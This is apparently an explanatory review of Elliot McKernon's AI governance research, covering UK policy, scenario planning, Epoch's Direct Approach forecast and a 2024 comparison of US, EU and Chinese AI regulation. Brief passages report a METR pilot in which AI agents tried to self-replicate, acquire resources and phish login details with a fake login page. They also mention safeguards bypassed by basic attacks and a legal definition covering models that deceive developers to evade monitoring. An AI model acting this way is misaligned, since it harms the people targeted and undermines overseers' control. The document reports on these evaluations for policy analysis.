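# Elliot McKernon's surveys of AI regulation and his work on governance scenarios

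## McKernon's early work on Britain's AI plans and on future scenarios, 2023 to 2025

Elliot McKernon researches AI policy at Convergence Analysis, a non-profit that studies how to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. He completed a PhD in mathematics at the University of Manchester in 2020 and has worked as a science communicator since, according to his biography in the magazine *Humanist Perspectives*. In 2024, he and his colleague Deric Cheng compared AI regulation in the United States, the EU and China. He later led a proposal for government registries of AI models.

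Convergence Analysis began in 2017 as a collaboration between David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain. In its launch announcement of March 2024, it divided its research into two programmes. In scenario research, it studies which futures are plausible and which strategies would hold up in them. In governance research, it examines specific policies that people are already calling for, such as a register of AI chips, to judge whether they are feasible, whether they would reduce risk and what harm they might do. A third programme, for public awareness, produces books and podcasts. The organisation is small, with nine staff and a budget of $950,000 according to its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*. McKernon worked on both scenario and governance research.

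McKernon's own views are clearest in an essay he wrote alone, *The danger from AI is real, but we can make it safe* (2023). He had signed the open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, yet he thought a complete halt infeasible. Too many people could see what they stood to gain, and persuading careful developers to stop might leave AI development to reckless ones. He looked instead to limits on computing power, safety controls built into chips, legal liability for developers and compulsory testing before release. He also noted that a fixed limit on computing power would permit more capable models each year, because, by an estimate he cited, the computation needed to train a neural network to a given standard halves every nine months.

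### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a Foundation Models Taskforce under the investor Ian Hogarth, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020. McKernon's *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, from October 2023, covered the taskforce's first months. It had started with a single AI researcher, but by then it was hiring academics and had signed up outside groups such as ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

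McKernon ended the mostly descriptive post by criticising the government's plans. They covered misuse and hinted at loss of control, but he thought it a shame that they did not address existential risk, the risk that AI ends human civilisation or permanently cripples it. The white paper behind the policy had mentioned that risk once. Other critics held the opposite view. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that the summit was mainly concerned with existential risk and that the fear had no grounding in reality. McKernon strongly disagreed. He suspected that much of the public saw the danger as a fringe idea, and he wanted the government to correct them. He offered no evidence for this suspicion, and his own footnote cited a colleague who read survey data as showing that the public already recognised the danger.

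The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, addressed part of this complaint. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned beforehand that humanity could, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI, but said nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. One of the eight main roundtables dealt with loss of control. In *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, McKernon paraphrases its participants as agreeing that current AI was controllable and did not act as an agent, and that some decisions should never pass to a machine. The claim about agents is now out of date, since companies sell models that carry out long tasks on their own. Participants in another roundtable called the companies' own safety policies promising but probably insufficient, and wanted them improved within months.

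The formal result was the Bletchley Declaration, a political commitment to identify shared risks and build policies to address them. In his post, McKernon gives the number of signatories as 29 in one place and 28 in another; Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) gives 29, including China. Britain also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test advanced models, do safety research and share information. McKernon stressed that the institute was not a regulator. It could inform policy but had no say over what a company released.

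Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. TIME reported that observers expected the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, to be tougher than Sunak. McKernon was more guarded in a post at the end of that month, calling the demands for stricter regulation rhetorical so far and noting that little was known about what the binding rules would contain. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had once wanted to compel developers to share test results with the institute, but that idea was no longer being mentioned. The government had planned to introduce an AI bill in the King's Speech but pulled it at the last minute, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. McKernon was mildly encouraged by the institute's first technical report, which found that basic attempts could get around the safeguards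 of every model it covered. He thought the findings were not especially new, but they showed that the state was acquiring some ability to test models itself.

His caution was justified, as more than a year after the election, Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* still described the AI bill as forthcoming. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security, though it still tests frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. That June, the US Commerce Department similarly turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

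International oversight has moved more slowly. Further summits followed in Seoul and Paris, and governments at Seoul agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. According to Opinio Juris, participants valued the summits' flexibility and informality. But informality also means that nobody has to comply with what the summits agree. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The same month six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

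### Planning for several futures at once

Nobody in 2023 could say how fast AI would advance, and policies that suit a slow advance may be useless in a fast one. Convergence responded with scenario planning, which tests strategies against several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. McKernon's colleague Corin Katzke reviewed the method in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024), which starts from the poor record of prediction. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. In one long tournament, specialists and skilled generalist forecasters argued for months about the risk of extinction from AI without their views converging.

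The planner first chooses parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that matter for the decision. Katzke's examples include how soon transformative AI will arrive and how hard it is to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The planner then gives each parameter a few possible values, and each combination of values is a scenario. Three arrival times and three levels of difficulty make nine scenarios, few enough for a person to think through one by one.

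The number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each give 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625 combinations. An analyst who reviewed one a minute, without sleep, would need more than 18 years. Kyle Kilian and colleagues, whose work Katzke reviews, used 14 parameters, which produced 15,116,544 combinations.

One way around this problem is to examine each parameter separately. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield did roughly this for EU competition law, where their parameters allowed 486 combinations. Katzke objects that this approach misses how parameters interact. For example, most people concerned about AI would rather have 20 years to prepare than five, but an early arrival might be better if safety turned out to be easy.

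The alternative is to prune the many combinations that make little sense because one parameter's value makes another's unlikely. Kilian and colleagues asked experts for forecasts on each parameter, then used a computer to find which values belonged together, and reduced their 15 million combinations to four scenarios. A planner can look for a strategy that does well in all four or, failing that, find out which forecasting question would settle the choice. The pruning is the weak point because, as Katzke notes, the four scenarios are only as predictive as the expert forecasts behind them, and distrust of expert forecasts was the reason for using the method.

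Convergence Analysis's research agenda of April 2024 gave priority to scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, because these would leave society the least time to adapt. Convergence also acknowledged that detailed scenarios might show careless developers a faster route to such AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew on Convergence's programme for its own scenarios and joined the network of scenario researchers that Convergence had founded.

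### Why transformative AI

In March 2024 McKernon and Justin Bullock argued for using the term "transformative AI" over the more familiar "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. They defined transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society", with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks. Usefully, this definition assumes nothing about how the system works internally. A narrow system would count if it made energy abundant, helped a dictatorship make itself permanent, or helped a terrorist design a virus that killed nearly everyone.

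They still wanted some link to measurable ability, so they used a scale by Google DeepMind researchers that ranks AI from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (better than everyone). Level 2, "competent", means doing better than at least half of skilled adults. The DeepMind team thought that a competent AGI might bring rapid social change, and McKernon and Bullock accepted this level as a plausible threshold for transformation. They proposed task automation as an indicator that transformation was happening, since earlier revolutions had also worked by changing which tasks were worth a person's time. They suggested that AI could transform society when it "automates a large fraction of current tasks".

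They did not say how large a fraction. Their sources set very different thresholds. The researcher Ben Garfinkel's benchmark was near-complete automation, a much higher bar than outperforming half of skilled adults. The indicator is a reasonable guide to economic change but a weaker one to the catastrophes that most worried Convergence. An engineered pandemic, one of their own examples, could transform the world without automating anyone's job.

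The post's more durable point is that building a transformative system and transforming society are separate events. The gap between them was often long for earlier technologies, but McKernon and Bullock expected it to shrink, partly because people now adopt new technology faster and partly because a system that acts as an agent may not need to be adopted first.

### From prediction error to a date

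In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, proposed the Direct Approach, a way to calculate when such a system might arrive. McKernon and Zershaaneh Qureshi found it hard to follow and wrote an explanation full of Star Wars jokes, *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024).

The calculation begins with loss. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how badly it predicts on average. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law:

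$L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the model (the numbers that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow.

Epoch reinterpreted that shrinking part as evidence. Suppose a judge has to decide whether a human or a model wrote a text. If a human wrote it, each token gives the judge a little evidence for the human author, on average equal to the model's loss above $E$. Moving from even odds to 90% certainty takes about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9). An ideal judge therefore needs more text to detect a better model, about 220 tokens if the model's loss is 0.01 above the minimum and about 2,200 if it is 0.001 above.

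Human judges are slower than ideal ones, so Epoch multiplies the length by a "slowdown factor", which McKernon and Qureshi label φ. In their chess example, an ideal judge could spot the machine after 25 moves, so a human who is ten times slower would need 250. Most games end within 100 moves, too soon for the human to tell. For science, Epoch sets the required length, ψ, at roughly one average scientific paper. Epoch assumes that a model whose writing passes as a scientist's for that long is as good at science as a scientist, and expects AI that can automate science to be transformative.

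The next step is to find the training compute, measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), needed to get the loss low enough. With DeepMind's exponents and the best split between model size and data, passing as human for ten times as long takes about three million times the compute. Epoch treats its answer as an upper bound, since AI might transform science without writing like a scientist, or transform society by some other route. To turn compute into a date, Epoch projects how fast algorithms will improve, how much developers will spend and how cheap hardware will become.

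The interactive version of the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. McKernon and Qureshi then changed the inputs. They also ran Epoch's separate Python version with a corrected scaling law, because Epoch had tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit and found that the published formula did not match the data.

| Version and setting | Median arrival |
|---|---|
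| Interactive model, Epoch's settings (φ between 6.6 and 433) | 2033 |
| Human judges somewhat better (φ between 5 and 100) | 2039 |
| Human judges nearly ideal (φ between 2 and 5) | 2076 |
| Required text ten times longer | 2057 |
| Python version, DeepMind's scaling law | 2054 |
| Python version, corrected scaling law | 2044 |

The ranges for φ run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. McKernon and Qureshi found none of these settings wildly implausible, and the median moved by more than 40 years. They warned against reading 2044 as Epoch's updated forecast, because the two versions rest on different assumptions. The correction still brings the date forward, and it cuts the median compute requirement from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Researchers who had relied on DeepMind's numbers might therefore expect transformative AI later than they should.

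Epoch offered the model as a theoretical framework and advised against relying on any particular date. McKernon and Qureshi also had doubts. DeepMind measured the law on internet text, and it might not apply to scientific writing. It might also fail at scales many orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, or developers might run out of data. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the sensitivity tests the most helpful part, and the table supports that view. The date depends so heavily on φ, which nobody had measured, that it is closer to a worked example than a prediction.

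In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how well its base models predict OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, used those data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Epoch's projection assumes that algorithms improve at a fairly steady rate, so a lasting change of this size would make its projected dates earlier. The change is not enough to calculate a new date, because the loss was measured on code rather than scientific prose, and φ and ψ are as uncertain as before.

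Loss also captures less of what models can do than it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* finds that progress sped up on most of its measures around when developers began to rely on "reasoning" models. These models use more computation while answering and get more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and the Direct Approach has no term for either.

### Threshold 2030

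In October 2024 Convergence applied the scenario method to economics. With the forecasting platform Metaculus, and money from the Future of Life Institute, it brought economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters to Boston for two days. Convergence Analysis' *Conference Report*, which Cheng, Bullock, Deger Turan and McKernon published in February 2025, counts 30 participants, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UN, the OECD and MIT. (Convergence's impact review says 25.)

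The organisers asked everyone to set aside their own expectations and accept three versions of 2030 in turn. In the mildest, AI systems are stronger forms of the language models of 2024 and still act only when instructed. In the second, they outperform people at 95% of well-defined tasks but cannot handle jobs with many parts, and they need supervision. In the third, they outperform people at all mental work and can replace them in nearly any job.

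In the written exercises, participants described unemployment of up to 40% and governments paying a universal basic income in the most advanced scenario. Across the scenarios, they expected owners of capital to gain at the expense of workers, and countries that lead in AI to pull ahead of the rest. Their numerical forecasts were more moderate. By 2030 they expected 6% more physicians, 9% fewer programmers, a 2% increase in global unemployment and a stable share of income going to labour.

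Much of this contrast comes from the design, because the stories assumed a given level of AI while the forecasts drew on what participants believed. Someone could describe 40% unemployment under the third scenario and still think that scenario unlikely by 2030. The report attributes the contrast to slow diffusion, with weak infrastructure and institutional inertia delaying the use of AI even where the technology exists. In a debate on labour's share of income, sceptics of a large change pointed out that the share had stayed flat through the arrival of the internet. Their opponents replied that AI was already moving from helping workers to replacing them.

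The report found that existing statistics were inadequate for tracking AI's economic effects and that there was a "glaring lack of research" on concrete policies to deal with them. It also called for experts to agree on what governments should be responsible for in an economy where AI does much of the work.

A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, later found similar caution. It questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, yet the median forecast in each group was annual US growth of 2.5%, half a point above the usual medium-term projections. When the researchers told experts to assume rapid progress, the forecast rose to around 4%. Scenario exercises also continue. Partnership on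 AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) announced a July workshop where unions, companies and civil society groups would work through a slow and a fast version of 2030, then decide what to start doing in 2026 under either one.

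## The 2024 review: how three governments regulated AI, tested it and tracked accidents

Between 11 March and 10 May 2024, McKernon and Cheng published nine posts on what the law already required of AI developers, each covering one topic. At the end of May they combined the posts into *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* (Cheng and McKernon, 2024). The order of names in McKernon's list of posts suggests that he led the ones on evaluations, open models, disclosure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and that Cheng led those on incidents, model registries, discrimination, cybersecurity and the overall structure of regulation.

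Each post explains why its topic matters, goes through the legal texts of the US, the EU and China, and closes with a part headed "Convergence's Analysis", which identifies gaps and predicts what governments will do over the next one to five years. Convergence Analysis (2024) chose these three governments because they were the most influential regulators and had nearly all the leading AI companies under their jurisdiction. It knew of no other topic-by-topic comparison. The posts were written quickly, which shows in places. For example, the evaluations post came out six days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act but still cites article numbers from earlier drafts.

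McKernon also wrote *A brief review of China’s AI industry and regulations* (2024) by himself. It opens with the size of the industry (a forecast $38.89 billion market in 2024, or 37% of the American one) and then summarises three sets of rules. He warned that he had relied on translations. He found almost nothing on how China had enforced its rules on synthetic media, beyond one case in which a court ordered a face-swapping app to apologise and pay compensation. The joint report has the same limitation, since it compares the text of laws far more than their enforcement.

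### The choices behind an AI law

The comparison uses the framework from Convergence Analysis' *Reviewing the Structure of Current AI Regulations*. A government first has to decide how to sort AI systems. If it sorts them by application, medical AI falls under medical law and hiring software under employment law. This uses existing rules, but a chatbot that gives medical advice and also screens job applicants fits no single category. Sorting by training compute treats the models that took the most computation as the most dangerous, although better algorithms and data weaken the link between compute and danger. Sorting by risk can mean testing a model for dangerous abilities or listing the uses that legislators consider risky. Governments can combine these methods, as President Biden's main executive order on AI did in 2023 when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological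 data.

A government also needs a "point of regulation", the place in the supply chain where its rules apply. American companies held about 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so the US could restrict hardware at its source. The EU instead put duties on the companies that offer AI to people in Europe.

The framework also covers who enforces AI law and how broad each law is. A single agency can pool scarce experts and give developers one set of demands, but it may know little about medicine or employment, and the industry may find it easier to capture. Dispersed agencies know their own fields, but a new problem such as deepfakes may belong to none of them. One broad ("horizontal") law is comprehensive but may reach too far, while several narrow ("vertical") laws are easier to write and enforce but may conflict when one model has many uses. Cheng and McKernon did not rank these options,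 so the framework is better for describing a government's choices than for advising on them.

### The EU's single law

The EU AI Act is the clearest example of a broad law that sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, education and migration. Developers of high-risk systems must assess risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. Most other systems face only transparency duties or none. After the release of ChatGPT, legislators added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks. Cheng and McKernon inferred from the list of high-risk uses that the EU's priority was citizens' rights. They also noted that companies received few protections and faced fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

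The 2024 review called enforcement of the EU's AI Act centralised because the Act created a European AI Office. This was only partly right, since the Office supervises general-purpose models but national authorities enforce most of the other rules. Some countries have been slow to set up these authorities, which was one reason for the amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments were signed on 8 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table combines the new timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, with the list of banned practices in the European Commission's *AI Act*.

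| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, but no fines yet for their developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education (originally August 2026) |
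| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The high-risk rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards were not ready. These standards translate the Act's general duties into specific procedures, and the law presumes that a company that follows them complies with the Act. According to the European Parliament briefing, Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

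Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the changes only give the EU more time. Cheng and McKernon presented strict requirements for high-risk systems as a defining feature of the Act, but those requirements still do not apply.

### China's narrow rules

China took the opposite approach. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, led the drafting of separate rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Cheng and McKernon concluded that China's priority was social control, citing the rules' references to "Core Socialist Values" and wording vague enough for the regulator to enforce as it pleased.

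That is a fair reading of the rules on content, but the rules also have other purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) agreed that information control was a central goal of all three sets of rules, but also found limits on price discrimination and protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. McKernon's review covers the worker protections too, and includes economic ambition among the government's motives. He also quoted lawyers who had compared the draft and final rules on generative AI. The draft required developers to ensure that training data were accurate, while the final version required only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese policy as alternating between control and growth, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technological and economic position.

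Cheng and McKernon expected the narrow rules to lead to a comprehensive AI law. China's cabinet had announced a plan for one in June 2023, and Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reported that a first draft might not appear until late 2024. China still has no such law. The law firm HSF Kramer describes regulations on specific matters but no unified one, and another firm, Morrison Foerster, lists newer measures for AI services that simulate human personalities and emotions. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), so the prediction may come true late. The precedent Cheng and McKernon cited also suggested a long wait, since they traced China's internet rules from the 2000s to a general cybersecurity law in 2017.

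They also described Chinese regulation as inward-looking, which is less true now. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that is already public and access through websites and apps. Until the government finalises the list, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

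### American orders, chips and state laws

In the US, Congress was deadlocked, so the Biden administration acted through executive orders and federal agencies. Cheng and McKernon called the 2023 Executive Order the first coordinated attempt to govern AI across the federal government. They also wrote that the order lacked binding regulation and that chip export controls were the only binding American action. They contradict this in their post on evaluations, where they note that the order required developers of certain powerful models to give the government the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

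They warned that a new president could easily reverse such orders. President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than eight months after their report appeared.

The chip controls have lasted longer. Rules from October 2022 barred exporting advanced chips to China, along with the equipment and expertise for making them. Cheng and McKernon saw these rules as evidence that competition with China drove American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds a more specific motive, the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance.

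A president can also loosen these controls without Congress, which the 2024 report does not mention. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule that would have extended chip controls to most of the world. That December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Chinese companies still have limited access to leading chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Huawei has responded with a system designed to link up to 8,192 of its own processors into a single computer.

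The main omission in the American part of the report is state law. This was understandable in early 2024, when no state had a law aimed at frontier models. But California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, though the governor vetoed it that September. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law 11 days before the report appeared.

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and requires reports of serious safety incidents. Business Today's *Not easy to compare US, EU and China AI regulation* now describes American regulation as mainly a state matter. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds a growing conflict between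 the states and the federal government, which it attributes partly to the political influence of technology companies. The 2024 report explained federal policy well but left out the states, which have since imposed the binding American duties on frontier developers.

### Requiring tests that did not exist

In their post on evaluations, McKernon and Cheng separated three things that people want to know about an AI model: what it can do, how likely it is to cause harm, and whether its goals match those of its users and humanity. They illustrated the state of the art with a pilot by the evaluator METR, which tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. METR built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. All four found a password stored in a file system, but none stole a university student's login details with a fake website.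 One agent researched a different person with the same name as its target and made an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page.

METR concluded that the agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but warned that better software or larger models could soon change that. For McKernon and Cheng, the example showed how immature the field was. A test could show only that particular agents had failed at the time, which was a poor basis for certifying a model as safe.

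They therefore argued that governments could not require developers to pass specific safety tests until reliable tests existed, and that until then legislators could write only vague duties. The 2023 Executive Order told agencies to develop guidelines and testing facilities. The earlier, non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights accepted that a system might be withheld because of a test, but did not specify which results should lead to that. McKernon and Cheng feared that without good tests, the world would probably discover a serious danger through an accident or a near-miss.

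The EU's experience supports much of this argument. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but it does not say which tests they must use. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested technical standards for these models, according to the European Parliament briefing, and was pointing developers to a voluntary code of practice. Legislators were therefore able to impose a general duty to evaluate models before the tests were ready, which McKernon and Cheng's strongest wording seems to rule out, although developers still choose most of the tests.

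China is a partial counterexample. McKernon and Cheng could not find out what its mandatory "security assessments" contained, but a Chinese standards committee had published quite specific criteria for generative AI at the end of February 2024, three weeks before their post. These included a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a 90% pass rate on a sample of answers. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers from April to June 2024, found that the procedures companies faced were poorly formalised and constantly changing. The criteria mostly concern forbidden content, which is far easier to test for than an ability to escape human control.

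McKernon and Cheng also thought regulators had too little staff, money and technical knowledge to build good evaluations themselves. They thought the new AI safety institutes, then less than a year old, might be an exception. The British institute has since become a capable tester of frontier models, so a government can acquire the expertise by funding a specialist body. Their doubt still seems reasonable for ordinary regulators, which would need experts in weapons or cybersecurity as well as in AI.

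McKernon and Cheng's last argument was that AI evaluation needed more independence. Leading AI companies did nearly all meaningful evaluation research in private and had an obvious conflict of interest. Outsiders had little financial reason to compete, and McKernon and Cheng could name only one reputable independent group, METR, that audited frontier models for dangers other than misaligned goals. They wanted more independent evaluation systems within five years, by March 2029, and expected legislators to demand them.

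The EU's code of practice asks for outside evaluators in many cases, and California makes large developers disclose to what extent they used any, but neither amounts to compulsory independent testing. METR now has more access to AI companies' internal information. Anthropic gave it internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and another proposal would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither was law on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

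### Learning from accidents

Incident reporting is the fallback when testing misses a danger. Convergence Analysis' *AI Incident Reporting* contrasts two American models. One is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets anyone confidentially tell NASA about a near-miss or an unsafe practice. NASA does not regulate airlines, and aviation workers who report usually receive limited immunity. The system circulates non-binding warnings and recommendations. Cheng and McKernon credited it with a drastic fall in aviation deaths, though aircraft and training were also improving, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the system caused.

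The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces workplace standards, investigates injuries and unsafe practices, and fines employers. This lets regulators punish negligence, but it also gives employers a reason to report no more than the law requires, so regulators are unlikely to hear about mistakes that nearly caused an accident.

In March 2024, Cheng and McKernon predicted that within two to three years (by March 2027), the US, the EU and China would all require severe AI incidents to be reported, broadly following the OSHA model. The prediction included rules not specific to AI, such as cybersecurity rules that would also apply when AI caused the damage.

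- **EU:** The prediction has come true for the most powerful models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A separate duty covers high-risk systems, but it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027. The 2024 post names the European Data Protection Supervisor as the recipient of those reports. In the final Act they go to national market surveillance authorities.
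- **China:** The prediction has come true, and by the expected route. Cheng and McKernon described draft cybersecurity rules that gave operators one hour to report major incidents, such as a loss of utilities or transport for more than 100,000 people. The final rules took effect in November 2025, with the one-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure and longer limits for others.
- **US federal government:** No general law requires AI developers to report incidents. But the prediction also counted rules for particular industries, and by that standard it was partly true before they made it. Since 2021 the federal road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.
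- **US states:** California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* advises developers to prepare for its 72-hour limit with automated monitoring, because manual review will be too slow.

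The prediction was therefore accurate for the EU and China. For the US, it was accurate only if one counts the states or industry-specific rules, though Cheng and McKernon had been thinking mainly of federal agencies.

Cheng and McKernon regarded compulsory reporting as a minimum and identified three things that AI still lacked. One was a confidential, non-punitive reporting channel like aviation's. The EU now has a tool for anonymous whistleblowers and California protects employees who report dangers, but both serve mainly to expose misconduct to the authorities, and neither gives a developer immunity for reporting its own mistake. Public databases do not replace such a channel either. The AI Incident Database, which Cheng and McKernon considered the most prominent, collects news and other public reports, so it misses whatever companies keep private. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown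 University, found only two organisations that actively gathered incident reports from the public.

Another gap was the reporting of near-misses. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. California's is slightly broader, because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine safety-critical industries for lessons on near-misses and on how to combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. According to PaperNotes' summary, the industries include nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and railways, and in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident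 reports for general-purpose AI.

Cheng and McKernon knew of no serious proposal for international coordination on AI incidents, although aviation and nuclear power had long had international systems. They expected discussion of one within two to three years, after national rules were in place. That discussion has begun before the national rules are in place. The OECD published a common framework for incident reports in February 2025, and the signatories of the Paris Call promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the US had announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. None of these measures yet requires companies to report incidents to an international body.

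## The 2024 review: open models, security, bias, labelling and weapons hazards

McKernon and Cheng also reviewed five narrower topics and found little binding law on most of them. The EU's entries in the table come mainly from the AI Act, which had not yet taken effect.

| Topic | United States, 2024 | EU, 2024 | China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | A consultation and a report to the president | Exemptions for some open models | No specific rules |
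| Security of frontier models | Largest developers had to report how they protected their models | "Adequate" protection for models with systemic risk | Strict data protection laws, but nothing specific to models |
| Discrimination | Older civil rights law, plus non-binding guidance on AI | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | "Effective measures" against bias in generative AI |
| Labelling | Plans for standards and guidance to federal agencies | Labels on deepfakes and watermarks in AI output | Visible labels and watermarks |
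| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) hazards | Reports of tests for biological risks, and screened DNA orders for federally funded research | A mention in the preamble | No specific rules |

### Open models

A developer can publish a model's weights (its trained parameters), training data, code or any combination of these. In Convergence Analysis' *Open-Source AI*, McKernon and Cheng therefore described openness as a spectrum. Meta's Llama 2 was in the middle, since anyone could download and adapt the weights but Meta kept the training data and training code private. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call openness "neither all or nothing" and want the law to distinguish between a model's components.

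McKernon and Cheng could not tell whether Llama 2 would count as open source under the EU AI Act, because its source code was not public. The final Act does not require developers to publish training code. A general-purpose model qualifies if it has a free licence and its developer publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use. The obstacle for Llama is its licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences with such limits.

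The post contradicts itself on the EU's exemptions for open models. It first says that the exemptions do not apply to foundation models such as the one behind ChatGPT, then correctly lists several exemptions that do. Developers of open general-purpose models need not draw up technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but they must still summarise their training data and have a copyright policy. They lose the exemptions if they charge for the model or if it poses systemic risk.

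The Act favours open models, but its drafters also recognised their dangers. McKernon and Cheng also claimed that it describes only the benefits of opening powerful models, though their own summary includes a passage that calls early notice to regulators especially important for open models. The final text explains that compliance measures may be harder to apply once a model is released. Another passage lists a model's release strategy and the potential to remove its guardrails among the factors that affect systemic risk.

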